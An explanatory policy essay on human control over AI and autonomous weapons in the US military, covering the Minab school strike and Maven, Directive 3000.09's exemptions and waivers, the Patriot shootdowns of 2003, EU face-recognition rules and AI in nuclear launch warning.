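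On that first day, American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of the later evidence points to an out-of-date record as the cause, although some early commentary blamed AI for choosing the school.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which draws on reporting about the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 but entered the note in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database. The Pentagon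 had cut the teams that work to limit civilian harm, and no one from those teams examined the site before the attack.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had relied too heavily on the AI system Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If both accounts are right, the staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that someone or something had checked the record, when nobody had. Pilots in flight simulators made a similar mistake when they missed a fault because the automatic system had not reported it.

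In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials instead emphasized stale data that people had compiled and fed into Maven, according to a summary in Air Force Times. Reports also conflict on how the military had classified the building. In March, one person familiar with the strike told reporters that the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later accounts describe the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard facility.

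A wrong record can cause a wrong strike without any AI, and it is hard to say whether a slower process would have caught this error. When a record may be out of date, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against recent satellite images, but The New York Times (2026) reported that they sometimes don't verify information in the opening days of a war. Maven put more strain on these checks by allowing commanders to prepare many more targets in the time available. The strain was also the result of a choice about staffing, because an hour of human checking for each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour day, which seems well within the means of the American armed forces.

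No official inquiry has yet published a finding about AI's part in the strike. The reported conclusions about over-reliance on Maven come from anonymous officials describing an unpublished Pentagon report. Those officials did not claim that Maven malfunctioned or picked the school by itself. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but that finding concerns the attack, not the tools the staff used.

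Members of Congress said that an outside general had submitted a first version of the report on the Iran school strike in April and that Central Command had held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, The Straits Times reported that advisers to the defence secretary intended to delay the report's release until after the November midterms, while the Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was still under way. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

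AI could also help prevent a repeat. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found anomalies. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing the intelligence with public maps and having a human review any site where the two disagree. Such tools give officers evidence they can check and a reason to refuse a target. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, formal authority keeps some force under these conditions.

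### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it or announce the change. Bloomberg journalists obtained it, and NDTV carries their report.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning a human initiates each action, and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for effects and for obeying the law of war. It also calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

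Letting AI initiate an attack would change what happens when the officer does nothing. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets and she has time to examine 70. If she must approve each one, the other 30 are not struck. If the system acts unless she stops it, it strikes all 30 without human review. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback has moved from no strike to a strike. The officer would have much less control, even with the same software and the same amount of time.

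Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The assurance is also narrower than it sounds. The official did not define which decisions are critical. A program that ranks 1,000 targets for an officer to approve does not "autonomously select" any of them, but it may largely determine which ones she sees.

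The Joint Staff changed an official text, which is more than gradual erosion in practice, but the change was not open, because people outside the government could not read the revision and so could not object to it. The public can still read only the 2018 edition. The White House has separately given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, so the department may soon have to put some of the revision's ideas into a binding rule.

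### Anthropic and the final decision to use force

The Pentagon also disagreed with Anthropic, which provides AI tools for its classified networks, over who should make the final decision to use force. The company insisted that humans should, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude.

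The Pentagon maintains that a human already makes every such decision, so the two sides disagree mostly about who can change that rule. The department can change its own policy later, as the April doctrine suggests it might. If a supplier makes human decisions a condition, the department would need the supplier's agreement, or a different supplier, to drop the requirement. A fair objection to giving a company this power is that voters can remove a government that handles force badly but cannot remove a software firm. However, a company that knows its product fails in some uses has good reason not to sell it for them.

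How long Anthropic's position would last depends partly on its grounds, since an objection based on reliability weakens as the systems improve. Ramos, a former officer in the US Army's Rangers, offers an objection meant to hold even if the technology gets better. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were close, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that pointed out contradictions might have helped him, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that close combat among civilians requires judgment that computers cannot supply, and that a human must answer for the decision. His opponents could also use his example, since a human with ample information and full authority made the mistake.

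Even if Anthropic had got everything it asked for, a rule about the final decision would not have kept Claude out of the earlier steps. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude in the strikes on Iran hours after Trump's order, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Central Command could have used Claude in all these ways with a human approving every strike. Olson adds that the Pentagon had built Claude so deeply into its systems that replacing it would take months, so even the president could not remove it at once.

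## Exceptions for speed and emergency in autonomous weapons policy

Some attacks arrive faster than an officer can approve a response, so rules on autonomous weapons usually make exceptions for them. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review the most autonomous weapons, exempts some defensive weapons from that review, and allows a waiver when the military need is urgent. The exceptions are public, but it is much harder to observe whether the armed forces rely on them so often that decisions reserved for humans are passing to AI.

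### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as a given formation of tanks, so a weapon that attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

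A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its software finds and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the selected ones and times the shot, as long as the operator controls the selection. An officer who approves a target from a machine's shortlist counts as having selected it, no matter how little she knew about it.

The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where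 and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who has studied what an autonomous drone attacks and who else is in an area could release it there for two hours and satisfy the directive without seeing the target.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It defines weapons that attack without further human intervention and explains how to get them approved. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. But in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have been describing how American forces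 operate. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also expected a revision to keep "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems".

People inside and outside the Pentagon have misread the directive in opposite ways. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. People who think the directive already guarantees human approval of every strike have little reason to ask Congress for that guarantee.

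### The senior review and the ways around it

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it. The officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will stop or consult its operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the kind of target requires a new review.

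The directive exempts four categories. The largest is semi-autonomous weapons, and Gubrud (2015), in a critique of the original version, thought this exemption allowed weapons intended to kill people as long as they fitted the definition. Another covers weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The other two cover supervised autonomous weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, or that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. These weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review, and must meet the requirement of appropriate human judgment.

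The defensive exemption has grown. In 2012 it covered manned bases and manned platforms, and the 2023 revision added uncrewed vehicles and defensive weapons stationed away from the base they protect. Horowitz described the revision as a whole as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

Warfare has changed more than the wording of the exemption. A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defender can handle one at a time. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research centre, reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day. A base facing such raids every night could keep its defences in autonomous mode every night and remain within the exemption. The emergency provision would then be routine practice, even though nobody had stretched its wording.

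Some weapons also fit more than one of the directive's definitions, depending on the mode they are in. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which defends against rockets, artillery and mortars. The directive partly addresses this problem by treating any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous when deciding whether it needs the senior review. But once a weapon has approval or an exemption, the unit using it chooses the mode.

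For any other autonomous weapon, one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The law of war and the requirement of appropriate human judgment still apply under a waiver, but it removes the main check on whether the weapon meets that requirement, which is the review by three senior officials.

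### How approval becomes supervision

The argument for letting a defensive weapon fire by itself is that people may not have time to approve the launch. An interceptor must launch early enough to reach the incoming missile, and the radar and software use some of the time before then. If people need longer than what remains, a rule requiring their approval prevents the battery from firing in time. A commander who wants her unit to survive will therefore let the system fire unless someone stops it.

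A supervisor has no more time than the person who was too slow to approve a launch, and she must also decide whether the object on the screen is really a missile. Supervision helps only if she can spot a wrong identification faster than she could have confirmed a correct one, or if the system delays its launch to give her time.

Operators of the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can have little time to decide whether to fire. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration rather than the system's actual performance, that the radar detects a ballistic missile 90 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres per second. It will land in 60 seconds. To hit it 15 kilometres away, the closest acceptable distance, an interceptor that averages 1 kilometre per second needs 15 seconds. The missile covers 22.5 kilometres in that time, so the battery must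 launch while it is still 37.5 kilometres away, 35 seconds after detection. If the software takes 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, people have 25 seconds to decide.

| Attack | Time left for people | Time per missile |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, detected at 90 km | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Five missiles, detected at 90 km | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| One missile, detected at 60 km | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
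| Five missiles, detected at 60 km | 5 seconds | 1 second |

An officer who needs 15 seconds to read the display, consult a colleague and press a button can meet the deadline only in the first case. When five missiles appear at 90 kilometres, she has time to approve one launch, and the battery does not fire at the other four. In automatic mode the system can engage all five. If the system waits until the last useful moment to fire, she can examine one missile and veto that launch. If it fires as soon as it has classified the missiles, which leaves time for a second shot, she can only try to abort interceptors already in the air.

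The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This assumes that operators have time to intervene. An operator can do so when a gun keeps firing at the wrong target for half a minute, but she may not have time if a single interceptor is heading for an airliner.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, without injuring anyone.

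A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It did so because of how the aircraft was flying and because the Patriot received no reply from the transponder that identifies friendly aircraft. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had held their fire.

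A human gave the order to fire on the Tornado, but apparently no one gave such an order in the F/A-18 case. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. She had not ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were available.

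The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and so many coalition aircraft flew past so many batteries that even a very unlikely mistake was bound to happen eventually. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and weak communication between units. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

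Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the invasion, so any aircraft a Patriot crew saw was almost certainly friendly. A person who knew this and had time to think could have overridden the system. But the crews were using settings and habits meant for a saturation attack, which never came. An exception meant for speed had become normal practice, though nobody had ordered the army to remove people from the decision.

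The Tornado case also shows the limits of returning the decision to a human. The officer who approved the shot had roughly twice the 25 seconds in the first row of the table, and she still accepted the machine's output. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to check the output, for example through a working link to a unit that knows where friendly aircraft are.

### Lives lost by waiting

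The same batteries' record also supports automatic defence. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were covering, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. A missile that gets through can kill far more people than died in the two shootdowns. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software of the Patriot battery guarding the area had kept it from tracking the missile.

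The attack on the USS *Stark* is a clear case of people dying when an automatic defence was not active. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at this American frigate in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried Phalanx, an automatic gun built to shoot down such missiles, but the crew had left it in standby mode because they were not at war with Iraq and did not expect an attack. Automatic mode might have saved the sailors, but it would also have let the gun fire by itself while the ship was surrounded by civilian traffic.

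Leaving the decision to people does not guarantee a better one either. In July 1988 the crew of another American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. In this case, the crew would have done well to rely on the system's data.

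These cases strongly support supervised autonomy in a narrow setting, where the attack is under way, the target is a missile or drone, and waiting means losing the ship or the base. CSIS makes a broader argument. Most drones depend on a radio link to their operators and become useless when jamming cuts it. CSIS maintains that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It recommends experimenting now, in American training exercises, so that commanders learn how the software fails before they have to use it in a war.

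This is a reasonable case for faster testing, but it concerns months rather than seconds. A warship under attack cannot wait for a review, but a programme to buy attack drones usually can, unless soldiers are already dying for lack of them. If officials describe both as urgent, the case for the drones seems stronger than it is. A delay in approving a weapon may still lead to deaths, but anyone who wants the waiver should be able to say who is at risk and roughly how soon.

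### A thin public record

The Pentagon has published very little about how often it uses the senior review. In November 2023, the Associated Press reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons.

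Even exact counts of reviews and waivers would be hard to interpret. Few reviews could mean that the armed forces had proposed few autonomous weapons, that most proposals were exempt, or that developers held back because they wrongly believed the directive banned such weapons. Few waivers could mean that officials were strict, or that the exemptions were broad enough to make waivers unnecessary.

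Congress now receives more information than the public does. It must be told of any change to the directive within 30 days and receive an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also requires the secretary of defence to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The law doesn't require the notice to be published, and the committees receive it after the waiver has taken effect, so they can object to the waiver but cannot block it.

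### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce a new version of Directive 3000.09 and required a further review every year. It also tells the national security agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while keeping commanders accountable and AI systems controllable. It defines controllable systems as ones that people can monitor and correct, which is compatible with either supervision or prior approval.

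The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces rely on. This bears on the dispute with Anthropic, because a supplier that required human approval as a condition of use would be claiming the power to block uses without it. If the order takes full effect, the human role will depend on the government's own rules, so the wording of the directive will matter more.

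A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter (Gallego, 2026) how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from AI systems that are not themselves weapons. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents, since a host country that suffered one could close its bases to American forces. He requested answers by 26 June, and told NOTUS some days after sending the letter that he had heard nothing.

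The deadline passed without a new directive. None had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* summarises in Russian, and there was still no public sign of one in early December. The Pentagon may have finished a draft without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April. The 2023 text remains in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

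The same report says that on 4 September, the last day of a session of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats had several requirements removed from a draft set of advisory rules. One would have required a human to verify any target chosen by AI before a strike, and others would have required such systems to work predictably and reliably. The report relies on three unnamed people who knew about the closed discussions. If their account is accurate, the United States was objecting abroad to a requirement that its own officials say American forces already meet.

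Critics of the current text disagree about what a rewrite should do. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said the policy did not need a broad rewrite. By 2026, *Defining Autonomy* proposed extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because lethal decisions increasingly happen in that software. The change would bring more systems under the senior review, although the paper's main aim is to field them faster. The new definition would exclude a program that only proposes targets, as long as a person approves each one.

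Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). NOTUS reported that the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not explain what that judgment would look like. Moving the phrase from a directive into a statute would make it harder for the Pentagon to drop, but would not settle whether a supervisor with five seconds to act meets the standard. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he too wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

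### Faster approval and a new command

A later Pentagon memorandum addresses a different kind of delay, in approving systems that shoot down or disable drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the announcement. Officials who approve such systems must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request, they must document their reasons and send them to a central task force. If they do nothing for 30 days, the applicant notifies the defence secretary's office. Lawyers generally have ten days to complete their reviews. The Pentagon soon issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, as Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

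The memorandum covers permission to buy and field equipment. It expressly leaves the rules for operating that equipment unchanged and gives AI no new authority to fire. It does change the incentives of the people who approve weapons, because they must now justify a refusal in writing and a slow answer attracts attention from their superiors. An official who doubts a system's software has to make her case within a fixed time. That may be right for a jammer the army has already tested, but it would be a poor model for the senior review of autonomous weapons, which is meant to make someone stop and ask questions.

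Hegseth also wants a new headquarters for autonomous weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said when he announced it on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability. If Congress does not pass the legislation the Pentagon wants, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum as quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

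The command is still a plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it without a new law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need one. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. The published plans do not exempt it from Directive 3000.09. But an organisation that exists to field autonomous weapons quickly will tend to see the directive's senior review as an obstacle, and it will have a four-star officer who can argue that view.

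### Europe's 24-hour rule for live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act has a different kind of urgency clause. Article 5 bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. In a justified emergency, the police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

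This clause delays the outside decision, whereas a waiver under the American directive removes it. Police who started without good reason also lose what they gathered. All police forces using the clause must notify the national regulators of each use, and the European Commission publishes annual reports based on national figures. If forces began using the emergency route for most searches, the authorities would at least have the records to find out.

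The clause gives the police a deadline for applying but sets none for the court's answer, so an emergency search can continue while the judge considers the application. Deleting the data also doesn't undo the scanning of everyone who walked through a station, or the effects of stopping the wrong person.

A 24-hour rule would be useless for the moment of firing, because nobody can call back an interceptor that has hit an airliner. A similar rule would suit the waiver better. The deputy secretary could let a weapon be fielded at once, on condition that the waiver lapsed unless the three officials completed their review within, say, 60 days. The law now requires only that the Pentagon tell Congress how long it expects the waiver to last.

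## Nuclear launch and the automation of warning and options

No published American rule lets software launch a nuclear weapon on the grounds that a human would be too slow. Only the president can order a launch. But in a missile attack, a president would depend on machines and staff for everything she knew about the attack and for her options for responding. As AI takes over more of the work of assessing attacks and drawing up options, it could gain real authority over a launch even though she still gives the order.

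### From the first signal to the launch

American warning satellites carry infrared sensors that can detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars pick the missile up later, once it rises above their horizon. Staff at warning centres compare the two signals and judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. If they think one may be, officers bring the president into an emergency call with military commanders, who describe the attack and the available responses, most of which the armed forces planned in advance. The president chooses a plan and proves her identity with a code. A command centre then transmits the order, and launch crews check that it is genuine before carrying it out.

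A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would take much less. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warns in *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* that the president could have ten minutes to decide. The document it criticises, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), maintains that several overlapping sensors would give the president enough time to gather information, and that the most plausible scenarios would allow time for full deliberation. It adds that American forces can withstand an initial attack, so the country doesn't rely on launching before the enemy's missiles land.

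The advocacy group welcomes that last point, and the two positions are partly compatible. A president whose submarines will survive an attack can wait to decide. But the United States has kept the ability to launch during an attack, and a president who wants that option must decide before the missiles arrive.

AI could be used at almost every step. It could classify heat signals, combine satellite and radar data, write the summary for the emergency call, and rank the prepared plans by their predicted effects. The ranking would shape the president's choice much as a target list shapes an officer's. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help commanders process information faster but must not make the decisions. American officials have said little in public about which parts of the warning system already use machine learning. Ordinary computers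 have processed warning data for decades, but machine learning may make the results harder for staff to check, because engineers can inspect a fixed rule about the brightness of a flash more easily than a pattern that software learned from examples.

### What successive commitments cover

The Pentagon promised in its 2022 review to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and the briefing, and "executing" covers the steps after the order. The promise does not exclude AI from either. For example, software could sort radar signals as long as a human had to approve the results before they went further. The review also does not specify which actions are "critical".

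In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their commitment covers only the decision itself. On 23 December that year, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. Under the act's nuclear provision, as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarises it, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how the weapons function or alter the way crews validate orders. The provision also preserves the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions", so a person has to do something, such as turn a key, before a weapon launches.

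Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this provision to the position that Biden and China had taken, but their joint statement concerns making the decision, while the act mainly concerns carrying it out. Neither limits AI in the earlier warning stage. The omission seems deliberate, since Encode, an advocacy group that helped to write the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while humans keep the final authorisation. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA*, reports that the drafters also saw a chance for AI to improve the modelling of weapons. The section is also weaker than an ordinary ban because its title calls it a "sense of Congress", a label for opinions that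 are normally not binding.

The proposals for fiscal 2027 would have more legal force. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a bill from March that would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would also forbid AI to select nuclear targets, a step that comes before launch. But the bill would make it Pentagon policy that AI may support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations in general. Lawyers would have to decide when a ranked list of targets counts as a selection rather than a recommendation.

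Days later Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise. It would also require reviews of AI systems whose failure would severely damage a mission, which ought to include missile warning. But its exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a warning program is not a weapon, so the bill as introduced could be read as exempting that program from review.

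The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted the Coons–Reed text on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's version bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but leaves out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. The House committee's version is sparser and defers more to the Pentagon. None of this is law yet. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and Congress was still negotiating the final act in late November, as Huber (2026) wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*

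| Text | Warning and briefing | Options and targets | The decision | Sending and carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions | The president decides | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| 2024 joint statement | No limit | No limit | Human control | No limit |
| 2025 defence act | No specific limit | No specific limit | Assumes the president decides | "Positive human actions" |
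| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | AI may assist | AI may not select targets | Human judgment | AI may not carry out a launch |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No nuclear ban | No nuclear ban | AI may not decide | Depends on how far "decision" extends |

Only the 2022 review covers every column. The wording alone can't show that the United States has since been clearing the way for AI in missile warning, because each text had its own purpose. Biden and Xi needed a sentence both governments would accept, and senators writing a ban have reason to name something nobody wants to defend. Wording can also shrink during diplomacy. The first version of the American-led declaration on military AI, in February 2023, repeated the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the version that other countries joined that November omitted it.

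Evidence of changed practice would be in purchasing, staffing and exercise records, which are mostly secret. But the narrower wording does change the standard critics could hold governments to. If warning software sent its assessment straight to the president without human review, that would probably break the 2022 promise but be consistent with the joint statement.

### Why an alarm can be confident and wrong

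Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system would certainly detect it. Suppose also that the system raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Over ten million days there would be about 10 real attacks and 1,000 false alarms, so 10 of the 1,010 alarms would be real. By Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause once its effect has appeared,

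P(attack | alarm) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

The makers of this system could fairly call it 99.99% reliable, since it gives a false alarm on only one peaceful day in ten thousand. The software might label a signal "missile attack, high confidence" because it closely matches a missile launch. If the screen shows only that label, the person reading it will probably think an attack is under way, which in this example is 99% likely to be wrong.

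If she had an hour, she could ask how often the system has raised false alarms and what else might have caused the signal, but in a few minutes she can only accept the label or distrust it. She still has full formal authority, but the software has reduced the evidence to two words that leave out the facts she needs to judge how reliable they are.

They also leave out the political situation, which matters as much as the machine's accuracy. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand that day, the same alarm from the same system would be real about 91% of the time. Someone has to know whether the world is in that kind of crisis. Software could estimate this too, but then the president's main reason to doubt the alarm would no longer be independent of the machine that raised it.

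A second sensor can help far more than a confident label. In the quiet-day example, there are 100 false alarms for every real attack. Suppose a satellite raises the alarm and a radar would also detect any real attack. How much the radar's agreement helps depends on how often it repeats the satellite's false alarms.

| Share of the satellite's false alarms that the radar repeats | Chance that an attack is real when both report one |
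|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so the same natural event will rarely fool both. But if one program processes the data from both, a fault in that program can produce the same error in each. A designer who merges them into a single display gives commanders a clearer picture but may unintentionally move them from the first row of the table towards the last. An AI system trained to combine every available source would carry the same risk, and its users might trust each alarm more because they would see more sources behind it.

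### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, displayed a large Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning system, and screens at other command posts showed the same false attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected any missiles, and called off the alert.

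The sensors had been right, and the fault lay in the computers between them and the commanders. The officers' doubt mattered because it led them to check the sensor data directly. If they could have reached that data only through the faulty computers, they would have had only a hunch to set against a detailed picture of an attack.

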